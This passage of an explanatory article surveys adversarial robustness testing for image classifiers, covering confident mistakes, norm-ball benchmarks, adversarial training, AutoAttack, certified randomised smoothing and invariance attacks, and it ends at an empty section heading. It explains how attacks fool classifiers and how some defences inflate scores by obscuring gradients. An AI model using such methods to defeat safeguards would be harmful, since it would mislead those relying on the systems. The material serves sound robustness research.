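# Testing for confident mistakes with human-judged adversarial inputs

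## Confident mistakes, abstention and inputs humans can label

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A confident mistake is a wrong label that a classifier returns, without abstaining, for an input that people can label beyond doubt. The term comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* by Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018). They urged designers to aim for systems that never make such a mistake, and outlined a contest in which attackers may submit any picture and human judges decide what it shows. They had in mind cases like a self-driving car whose vision system reports with high confidence that the road is clear while somebody stands in it. It is difficult to find out whether a given classifier meets that aim.

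### Confidence scores

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Their last step, the softmax, turns the raw outputs into one positive number per label, and these numbers add up to 1. The network answers with the label that has the largest number, and that number usually serves as the confidence score. For example, a network that gives 0.93 to "bird" and 0.07 to "bicycle" answers "bird" with a confidence of 0.93. These numbers look like probabilities, but the computation doesn't guarantee that such an answer has a 93% chance of being correct.

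Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Image networks of the 2010s had a reputation for overconfidence. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older families of image model with three newer ones and found that the newer ones tend to be underconfident on familiar data, with accuracy higher than their confidence. On blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar pictures, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both groups, but less in the newer models.

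Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 1% of the predictions it makes at 99% confidence, or 10,000 in every million. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) describes overconfident errors as frequent in modern neural models and worse in large language models. For models that answer questions about pictures, *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports that, in a manual review of 1,000 samples, most of the confident wrong answers came from visual details that the model had misread or that were not in the picture.

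### Average error and worst-case error

The usual way to grade a classifier is to measure its error rate on a test set, which consists of labelled examples held back from training. This estimates the average error, the chance that the classifier gets a random input from the same source wrong. Worst-case error concerns whether the classifier gets any input in a specified set wrong. An attacker who can choose the input cares about the worst case, and a classifier with a very low average error can still get some inputs in that set wrong.

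Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an artificial task in which a network made no errors on a large random test but still failed on inputs chosen to mislead it. They drew random points from two spheres with a common centre, in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a network to tell which sphere a point lay on. A point's distance from the centre always determines the right answer. After training on 50 million points, the network labelled 20 million new ones without error. The researchers then took random points and moved each one along its own sphere, in whatever direction most increased the network's loss (the penalty for a poor answer that training tries to reduce), until they found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error lay on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest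 two of 10,000 random points lay 1.25 apart.

The geometry explains much of this. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this bound is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10, wherever the errors lie. The proof covers only the spheres, but *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes a looser parallel for image networks. A linear classifier that errs on 1% of random disturbances of size 5.54 must also err on some disturbance of size 0.23, and several neural networks approximately followed the same relation in experiments.

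Training on more examples may or may not help. Gilmer and his co-workers also tried a simpler network on the spheres, with a decision boundary they could write down exactly. It makes no errors if and only if 500 coefficients all lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training points, every coefficient ended up in this range. With a million points, hundreds did not, although the researchers again found no errors in 20 million random samples. When they started the network with coefficients that produced no errors and continued training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps they could find errors again. A classifier with no errors is therefore possible, at least on a toy problem, but the researchers needed the formula to recognise it because they could not distinguish it from a flawed one by random sampling.

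*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that, on real images, an attacker can often lower a classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing, even if the classifier beats people on average.

### The oracle and the unambiguous input

A formula gives the right answer for the spheres, but human judgement is the only authority for photographs. Theorists represent that judgement with an idealised labeller called the oracle. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define the oracle as a function O that maps every possible input either to its true label or to the symbol ⊥, which means the input has no label. A digit-reading task has ten labels, and a picture of grey fuzz gets ⊥. The oracle covers far more inputs than any data set, since people would agree on the labels of many inputs that nobody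 has collected.

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is an input x that an attacker has chosen so that the classifier's answer f(x) differs from O(x). This would include grey fuzz that a classifier labels as a 7, so most definitions cover only inputs that people can label. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, also require the image to look realistic to people. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) allows unrealistic images if a person can recognise the class. This broader definition is better for studying confident mistakes, because realism doesn't help an attacker if the judges care only about what the picture shows.

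Nobody can consult the oracle itself. Brown and colleagues put a panel of people in its place and call an input unambiguous only when every judge gives the same label and is certain of it. One hesitant judge is enough to disqualify the image. With U for the set of unambiguous inputs, and a model that may return either a label or "abstain", the definition runs as follows. The model makes a confident mistake on x if

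- x belongs to U,
- f(x) is a label rather than "abstain", and
- f(x) differs from O(x).

This definition is narrower than everyday usage. A model that labels television static as a bird with a score of 0.999 hasn't made a confident mistake, because the static has no true label. A wrong answer about a bird so hidden by leaves that one judge is unsure doesn't count either. But the definition doesn't require a particular score. If a classifier can't abstain, every wrong answer on an unambiguous input counts, even one with a score of 0.51.

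### Coverage and selective risk

A model can abstain through an explicit third answer or through a threshold, so that it returns a label only when its confidence score is high enough. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a model as a pair (f, g), in which f is an ordinary classifier and g(x) is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains. Two numbers sum up its performance. Coverage is the expected value of g(x), or the share of inputs that the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs:

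selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / coverage

Here y is the true label, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E stands for the average over the source of the data.

Suppose a model labels 84 of 100 unambiguous images correctly, labels one wrongly, and abstains on the other 15. Its coverage is 85%. Its selective risk is 1/85, or about 1.2%, so its accuracy on the images it answered is about 98.8%. That would be a good result for many uses, but the model fails a test that allows no confident mistakes, and it would still fail if the one error had come among a million right answers.

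A stricter threshold might fix this, but the model would answer less often. If the wrong answer had a score of 0.97 and 30 of the 84 right answers scored lower, a threshold just above 0.97 would remove the error and those 30 answers, leaving 54 right answers and a coverage of 54%. Researchers plot this trade-off as a curve of risk against coverage, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains. The model at the far end of the curve always abstains. It makes no confident mistakes but is useless, so a claim to make no such mistakes means little without a coverage figure for ordinary images. With the stricter threshold, the repaired model makes no confident mistakes on these 100 images, but this is still a finding about averages, and an attacker would look for another image that the model mislabels with a score of 0.98.

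### The norm ball

Searching directly for confident mistakes would require showing people every candidate image. For most of the past decade, researchers avoided this by staying close to images that already had labels. They took a photograph x from the test set and considered every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is some measure of distance and ε is a small number. This set is called a norm ball. The most common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, for which a typical ε is 8 on a scale of 255.

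If an image is close enough to a labelled photograph, the reasoning goes, nothing that matters to a person has changed, so the image has the same label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. It turns a test set of 10,000 labelled photographs into 10,000 regions with known labels, which a computer can search for errors without human help. The distance limit also rules out trivial attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that nobody would be impressed by an attacker who replaced a cat with a dog, so the field needed a stand-in for "looks the same", and the norm was easy to compute.

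The inventors of this game meant it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that this had not happened, since the best defences optimised the norm-ball score more or less directly and were not robust to other kinds of attack. Rando and colleagues regard robustness in a norm ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and add that even the toy problem remains largely unsolved.

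Distance is a poor guide to what people see. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel is barely visible but is a large change by most measures. A small change can also alter the true label while the model's answer stays the same (an invariance example). The balls also cover very little of the space of possible images. Brown and colleagues considered the balls around 40,152 test images of 229 by 229 pixels, with each pixel allowed 32 of the 256 possible values. Their formula, 40,152 × (32/256)^(229²), puts the share at about 1 in 10^47,354. (The paper prints 10^4,494, which does not follow from the formula.) Both numbers overstate the problem, since almost all possible images are static with no label. A more useful figure would be the share of recognisable bird images that lie outside the balls, but nobody has a formula for it.

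Song and colleagues trained a generative network to draw handwritten digits from scratch and searched its output for digits that a target classifier got wrong. To establish what each digit was, they showed the image to five paid workers, who could also choose "none of these", and took the majority vote. One target classifier came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 94.2% of test digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter its answer. The search selected only new digits that this classifier got wrong, and the workers confirmed 88.8% of them as the digit intended. The guarantee still held, because it covered only small changes to the test digits. An unknown part of that 88.8% would not count as confident mistakes under a standard that requires the workers to be unanimous.

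### What an attacker may submit

The norm ball is one of many rules for what an attacker may do. Gilmer and colleagues sorted these rules into five action spaces, based on whether the attacker must start from an input someone else picked and what the finished input must look like.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A changed version of a given input that no person can tell from the original | A photograph with faint changes to its pixels |
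| Content-preserving perturbation | Any changed version of a given input, provided that the content survives | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, cropped to slip past copyright software |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | A spam email, which has to deliver its advertisement |
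| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The example in the first row comes from the laboratory, because Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attack that depended on an indistinguishable change. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, will accept a cropped picture. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of adding the subtle markings that papers often describe. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, that researchers nonetheless spent years mainly on the first two rows and moved on to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs only more recently.

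Brown and colleagues call their attackers unrestricted, but under this scheme their rule, "any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle", is content-constrained. The picture must contain a bird or a bicycle that the judges agree on, just as the spam must contain its advertisement, so static that triggers the label "bird" doesn't count as a successful attack. The attacker has no starting image to stay close to and doesn't have to make the picture look like an innocent submission. A model that withstood every attack under this rule would also withstand any alteration of a bird photograph that left an unambiguous bird, whether or not the alteration stayed within a norm ball.

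The rule also allows the crudest method, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. This attack would succeed within 100 tries against the model with 84 right answers and one wrong.

### The claim and its evidence

A model makes no confident mistakes if, for every x in U, f(x) is either O(x) or "abstain". A single image can refute this claim, but confirming it is harder because U is far too large to list and a person has to look at each image to know whether it belongs to U. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the goal may be attainable only for tasks with unambiguous answers. They also warn that resistance to one attack is little evidence of resistance to another, because a model can withstand small changes to every pixel and still fail when someone rotates the picture slightly.

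Some would say that the standard is too strict to be useful. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both the contest proposal and the paper on action spaces, argued in a signed passage of the latter that designers should estimate how often attackers will be present and weight accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy under attack accordingly. In his example, one defended model is better than an undefended one only if attackers of a particular kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. This is sensible advice for choosing between two imperfect models, but it helps less when one error can kill somebody or when an attacker can reuse a single bad input many times. In those cases, the absolute claim is the one worth testing.

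Researchers have tried to justify it with mathematical proofs for norm balls, experiments in which people relabel altered images, and contests that award prizes for breaking a model. They have also studied how reliably human judges agree, derived statistical guarantees for models that may abstain, collected test sets of known errors, and measured how much effort it takes to break a model.

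## Proofs and scores for small perturbations

Researchers make two kinds of claim about norm balls. Some attack a model and count the test images that it still gets right. Others prove that no attack within the ball can succeed. Both are after the same quantity, the robust error:

robust error = E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

Here x is a test image with label y, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, a single wrong answer anywhere in the ball counts as an error for that image. With ε = 0, the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

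This is close to a count of confident mistakes. However, the formula compares the model's answer with y, the label of the original photograph, when it ought to use O(x′), the true label of the altered one. That is harmless only if no small change alters what people see. The formula also penalizes a model for abstaining as much as for labeling a bird a bicycle. To count confident mistakes, one would replace the condition in braces with "f(x′) is neither y nor 'abstain'".

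Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a 2021 paper that introduced a public leaderboard of the same name, point out that computing the robust error exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, this means that exact methods become hopelessly slow on large networks. An attack that finds a wrong answer settles the matter for that image, but an attack that finds nothing leaves it open, so robust accuracy is an upper bound. Proofs err the other way, because a proof method can fail on an image that no attack could break. For any set of test images, therefore,

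certified accuracy ≤ 1 − robust error ≤ robust accuracy.

For one small network on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the proven accuracy nearly matches the accuracy under attack. CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The network's developers proved that it labels 32.24% of test images correctly under any change of up to 8 on the 255 scale, and it still labelled 32.64% correctly when attacked with changes of that size. The true figure lies between the two, so about 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. However, the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly. The leaderboard's best models do far better, but nobody has a comparable proof for them.

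### Adversarial training

Nearly all the high scores come from adversarial training, which puts attacked images into the training process. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss L on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss in each ball:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the robust error, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The computer calculates the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. It moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that is more than ε from its starting value back to that limit, and repeats. Then it updates the weights using the altered image and the original label.

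Madry and colleagues made adversarial training the standard defence in a 2018 paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard, while an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images has a robust accuracy of zero. Adversarial training therefore works within the ball. But it optimises almost exactly what the leaderboard measures, so a high score alone can't show that the network has learned anything more general.

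### AutoAttack and inflated scores

Testing with a weak attack overestimates a model's robust accuracy. For years, developers chose their own attacks, and many published numbers were far too high. One defence from 2020, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. A standard set of attacks lowered this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.4% by running one of those attacks 30 times from different starting points.

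Defences like this often withstand attacks because they spoil the gradient, even though the network still gives wrong answers on some slightly perturbed inputs. If the network's output stays flat for small pixel changes and then jumps, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixels.

The standard set is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

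- two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss;
- a targeted attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs and needs no gradient.

The last one, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. An attacker who can use them should do better than one who can't, so if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, the software warns that the result may be unreliable.

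Because AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, a developer can defeat it without removing any errors. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude models that involve chance, solve an optimisation problem each time they answer, or have gradients that are generally zero. They also publish adaptive attacks, which an attacker tailors to one defence, and these still lower some scores. One recent entry uses MeanSparse, a component that developers add to an already trained network. It raised one CIFAR-10 network's score under AutoAttack to 75.28%, the highest on the list. When attackers used a smooth approximation of the component to calculate gradients, the score fell to 73.10%. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers tried images that had fooled a related network.

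### The scores in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on four of the leaderboards and noted in July that the newest of these models dated from 2024. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has 1,000. The top scores below come from Bunzel's figures, an April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

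| Test images | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Attacks counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack and adaptive attacks |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.22% | 42.66% | AutoAttack and adaptive attacks |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack |

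The scores in the second and fourth rows are probably a little too high. Both networks use the MeanSparse component, and adaptive attacks lowered the scores of three other networks that use it by between 2.2 and 3.1 points.

In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench was 65.87%. It has risen by about eight points since, and the current leader needed 300 million synthetic training images, compared with the 50,000 real ones in the data set. The leader gets 632 of the 10,000 test images wrong before any attack, and attackers have found small changes that make it get roughly 2,000 more wrong. None of these models abstains, so each failure is a confident mistake if human judges agree unanimously on what the picture shows. Some pictures will be too ambiguous for that, since they are tiny and blurred. But if one confident mistake breaks a model, the leader would pass only if all of the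 roughly 2,600 images were ambiguous.

### Certificates from random noise

A proof does not depend on how skilled the attackers are. Tracing every possible change through a network's layers is practical mainly for small networks, like the one with 32.24%. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a proof for randomised smoothing, which uses only the network's outputs and so works on networks of any size.

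The method builds a new classifier g out of an existing classifier f. To label an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds independent random noise to every pixel value of each copy, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Suppose that f answers A on at least a share pA of noisy copies, and any other label on at most a share pB. The proof shows that g returns A for every image within a Euclidean distance of

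R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

As before, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. Intuitively, an attacker who moves x by a small amount δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps the old one so heavily that the vote can't change much. An outline of the proof follows.

1. Consider any particular noisy image z. After the move, the density of the cloud at z is exp((δ · (z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²) times what it was before. This factor gets larger the further z lies in the direction of the attacker's move.
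2. Nothing is known about where f answers A, except that this region held a share pA of the original cloud. The worst case for A is a region made up of the points with the smallest factors. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.) These points fill everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. Only the distance along δ now matters. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the centre of the old cloud and ‖δ‖ less than that from the centre of the new one. The share of A is therefore still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).
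4. By the same reasoning, the share of any rival label is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).
5. A wins as long as the quantity in step 3 is larger than the one in step 4, which happens exactly when ‖δ‖ < R.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. At a distance of 0.5, A still has at least 61% of the vote, and at 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to one half.

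A radius of 0.64 is small. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each value moves by about 3 on the 255 scale. Spread over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, the same change moves each value by less than 0.5. The corners of the usual CIFAR-10 ball, where every value changes by the full 8, lie at a Euclidean distance of 1.74. For the radius to reach them with the same amount of noise, f would have to give the same answer on about 99.97% of noisy copies.

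Sampling also limits the radius the developer can certify. Nobody knows pA exactly, so the developer estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if f answers A on all of 100,000 copies, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA exceeds 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ = 0.5. The corners of the ImageNet ball in the table are about 6.1 from its center. More noise would extend the radius, but it would also obscure the picture, so f would make more errors. Because the certificate applies a theorem to a statistical estimate, it has a small, known chance of being wrong.

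The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If g classifies a photograph of a bird as a bicycle, the formula may well certify "bicycle" for every image nearby. Certified accuracy excludes such errors on the test set by counting only images with the right answer and a large enough radius. But the model's owner has no label for a new image from an attacker, and so can compute a radius but can't check the answer.

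### How much the balls cover

A certified accuracy of 60% at radius 0.5 means that, for 60% of the test photographs, g returns the test label for every image within 0.5 of the photograph. Since the test photographs are a random sample, the same should be true of roughly 60% of new photographs from the same source. The claim doesn't extend to pictures that the source would hardly ever produce, such as a child's drawing of a bird, or to photographs that somebody has altered by more than the radius.

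Brown and colleagues tried to quantify how many possible images lie outside these small perturbations. Almost all of the exponent in the corrected figure, 1 in 10^47,354, comes from the number of pixels. Each pixel contributes a factor of one eighth, and the 52,441 factors multiply to 1 in 10^47,359. The 40,152 test images reduce the exponent by less than five. With a trillion test images, the exponent would still be 47,347.

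The same photographs at half the width and height would give a share of about 1 in 10^11,939. Counting red, green and blue separately, as a colour image requires, changes the full-size figure to 1 in 10^142,072. The model and its errors are the same in all these calculations, so the share mainly measures resolution. It would be tiny even for a classifier that made no mistakes, because the count includes static.

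A more modest version of the argument still holds despite this objection. In a photograph of a bird in front of a plain grey wall, the wall could have any of 256 shades and the picture would still show a bird, but a ball that allows 16 steps in either direction covers only about an eighth of them. The bird's position, size, colouring and posture can also vary, as can the lighting. If there were 20 independent choices of this kind, with an eighth of the options inside the ball for each, the ball would contain about 1 in 10^18 of the resulting bird pictures. The number 20 is only an illustration, but the balls can miss almost all recognisable pictures even if the number of ways those pictures can vary is far smaller than the number of pixels.

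Nearly all recognisable pictures lie outside the balls, which is alarming only if models fail on those pictures. In principle, models could generalise well from the balls to the rest, and only attacks can show whether they do.

### Attacks from outside the ball

The simplest attack of this kind is to rotate the image. In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017), Engstrom and colleagues searched over small rotations and shifts. A grid search tries every combination from a fixed list of angles and shifts, and keeps any that the model gets wrong. With 30 angles and 25 combinations of horizontal and vertical shift, for example, this takes only 750 runs of the model. A one-pixel shift can turn black pixels white along a sharp edge, which changes their values by 255, while the norm ball allows a change of only 8. Brown and colleagues observe that a defender can't make a model look robust to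 this search by spoiling the gradient, because the search doesn't use one.

Training on rotated pictures is enough to defend against rotation, and the same is true of any other single alteration that can be listed in advance. Images generated from scratch are harder to anticipate. Song and colleagues used a generative network to draw digits that defeated a classifier with a certificate for 94.2% of test digits. However, handwritten digits are a very simple kind of image, and the certified networks of 2018 were small.

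In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on much stronger models. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%, and searched for pictures on which two of them disagreed. A network called BigGAN generated each picture from 130 adjustable numbers. For up to 500 rounds, a search program tried 22 settings of these numbers per round and favoured those for which one classifier gave higher confidence to, say, "lion" and the other to "race car". The program used only the classifiers' outputs. The researchers used eight classes and kept 1,008 pictures.

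Sixty people then looked at the pictures, ten per picture, and chose between the same two labels. They also marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. The classifiers agreed with them between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority vote of the other participants matched a person's answer between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. On pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers still matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

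This follows partly from the design. The two classifiers always give opposite preferences, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and their agreement rates must average 50%. No network stood out as especially close to human judgment, although the design would have allowed one classifier to match people's answers about 85% of the time and its opponent 15%. The errors are also ordinary classification errors. If all ten people correctly choose "lion" and a classifier gives "race car" a higher probability, then "lion" can't be the top answer among its 1,000 labels.

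These images are weaker evidence of confident mistakes. Participants couldn't answer "neither", and the researchers thought some of the pictures were ambiguous or hard to describe. Ten people who have to choose between a lion and a race car may all choose the lion without being sure there is one. A contest with stricter judges would reject some of these images, but probably not all, because when participants said they were certain, their answer matched the majority of the other participants about 93% of the time, and the classifiers were still at chance.

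### The case for testing the ball first

This is all consistent with what defenders of norm balls claim. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient", and Reznik and colleagues say explicitly that their pictures show no failure within the ball. The defenders argue on practical grounds that a tiny change to a clear photograph of a bird nearly always leaves a clear photograph of a bird, so a model that fails there has failed by any standard. The test also takes little effort to run and repeat. As long as the best CIFAR-10 model fails on a quarter of test images, there seems little need to look for harder examples.

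This argument is convincing for models that always answer, but it needs amending for models that may abstain. A model that abstains whenever an attacker has altered the image can have a robust accuracy of zero and still make no confident mistakes. The necessary condition is only that no image in the ball gets a wrong label, and the leaderboard doesn't measure that.

The argument also leaves open whether progress within the ball brings progress outside it. If it does, a leaderboard score could be a rough guide to the larger problem. One way to test this is to train against one kind of change and attack with another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein trained networks to resist attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. They found that a modified architecture made the networks more resistant to attacks limited by two other measures of distance.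 This is a mild test, because the attacker still makes small changes to a given photograph.

Evidence from less similar inputs is mixed. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on noisy and blurred photographs and on photographs from other sources. Nobody chose those photographs to cause errors, so the result is about average error. In an earlier experiment that Reznik and colleagues describe, Golan and others generated small images on which an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one disagreed, and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network. This result is the best evidence here that norm training moves a model closer to human judgement. When the search was for images on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed, it often produced images that people couldn't recognise, so the 2026 experiment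 used BigGAN.

That later experiment also included 17 other networks from the leaderboard that had not been used to generate the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. But with only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Because every network in the study had adversarial training, the results also don't show whether that training helped compared with none.

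For models that abstain below a threshold, the confidence scores matter as much as the answers. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained to resist perturbations with a cap on the change to any pixel were strongly underconfident. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. A simple rescaling of the scores removed most of the difference. But these networks were also worse than ordinary ones at giving low scores to pictures of things outside their ten classes, such as house numbers and textures. Those pictures have no right label, so an answer to one isn't a confident mistake. The result still suggests that a threshold would be a less dependable way to detect unfamiliar inputs with such a network.

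Adversarial training also causes errors on ordinary photographs. Bunzel compared the models with conventionally trained networks of the same design and found that the models were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points depending on the leaderboard. The most accurate conventional CIFAR-10 network in his comparison gets 0.5% of test images wrong, while the leader in robust accuracy gets 6.3% wrong. The test set attack would therefore need about 16 photographs on average to find an error in the leader, and about 200 to find one in the conventional network.

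## Experiments in which people relabel perturbed images

Checking whether small changes preserve an image's true label requires asking people to label the altered images. In several experiments, people gave new labels to images that were still inside the perturbation ball, the set of images within a fixed distance of the original. A model that kept its original answer on those images, as its developers wanted, was wrong.

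### Sensitivity and invariance examples

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error near a test image. In both, the classifier f labels the original image x correctly, so f(x) = O(x), and the attacker submits an altered image x\* with ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε.

- In a sensitivity example, f(x\*) differs from f(x).
- In an invariance example, f(x\*) equals f(x), but O(x\*) is a different label from O(x).

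The definition of a sensitivity example leaves out O(x\*) because it assumes that no change of size ε alters the true label. An invariance example must have a new true label, so a 3 smeared into unrecognizable grey fuzz doesn't count. The definition also needs the distance limit, because without it an attacker could replace an 8 with any ordinary 3 that the classifier labels as an 8.

Leaderboards count only sensitivity examples as errors. On an invariance example, the model returns the original label, so its answer is scored as correct. But if all the judges agree on the new label and the model doesn't abstain, it has made a confident mistake.

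*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives some simple cases. A classifier that answers "7" to everything has no sensitivity examples. A more realistic classifier first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most pixels in the digit images are already close to black or white, so changes smaller than 0.5 rarely affect its answer. An attacker can therefore turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a brightness of 0.49. People see a 4, but the classifier turns the new strokes black and still answers "1".

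The same team returned to the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, using a classifier that ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Sensitivity attacks that stay on the inner sphere always fail, so a tester who used only those attacks would find no errors.

### Why a better distance is hard to find

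The problem arises because the distance between images doesn't always match the difference in their meaning. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle O, which gives each image's true label, if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. In symbols, dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x) ≠ O(x₂). Otherwise, the distance is misaligned.

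Pixel distance clearly doesn't match human judgment of how much an image has changed. The researchers replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the picture by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that keeps its answer under every change of that size has to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

The general argument uses the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label:

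ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither O(x) nor ⊥ }

Suppose a model labels x correctly and gives the same answer throughout a ball whose radius is larger than ε\*(x).

1. By definition, the ball contains an image x₂ with a different true label.
2. The model gives x₂ the same label as x, because it gives that label to everything in the ball.
3. The model is therefore wrong about x₂.

Better training can't prevent this error, because a model that abstained on x₂ or gave it its new label would no longer be robust in the sense that leaderboards and certificates require. A smaller ball avoids the problem, but because the distance is misaligned, it can leave out images that are further away than x₂ and still have the original label, and the model may get those wrong. The safe radius also differs from image to image, while benchmarks use one ε for all of them. Jacobsen and colleagues found that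 some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than other pairs.

Tramèr and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 of their paper that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance for digits, someone could take one labelled picture of each of the ten digits and label any new digit by finding the closest picture. By the definition of alignment, the picture with the same true label is closer than the other nine, so this nearest-neighbour method would never make a mistake. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for two images with different labels.

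The lemma rules out only perfect alignment, a very strong condition that would require a flying sparrow to be closer to a penguin than to any bicycle. A norm ball just needs a radius smaller than ε\*(x) for the test images, which the lemma allows. Experiments are needed to determine whether the radii researchers use are small enough.

### The digit experiment

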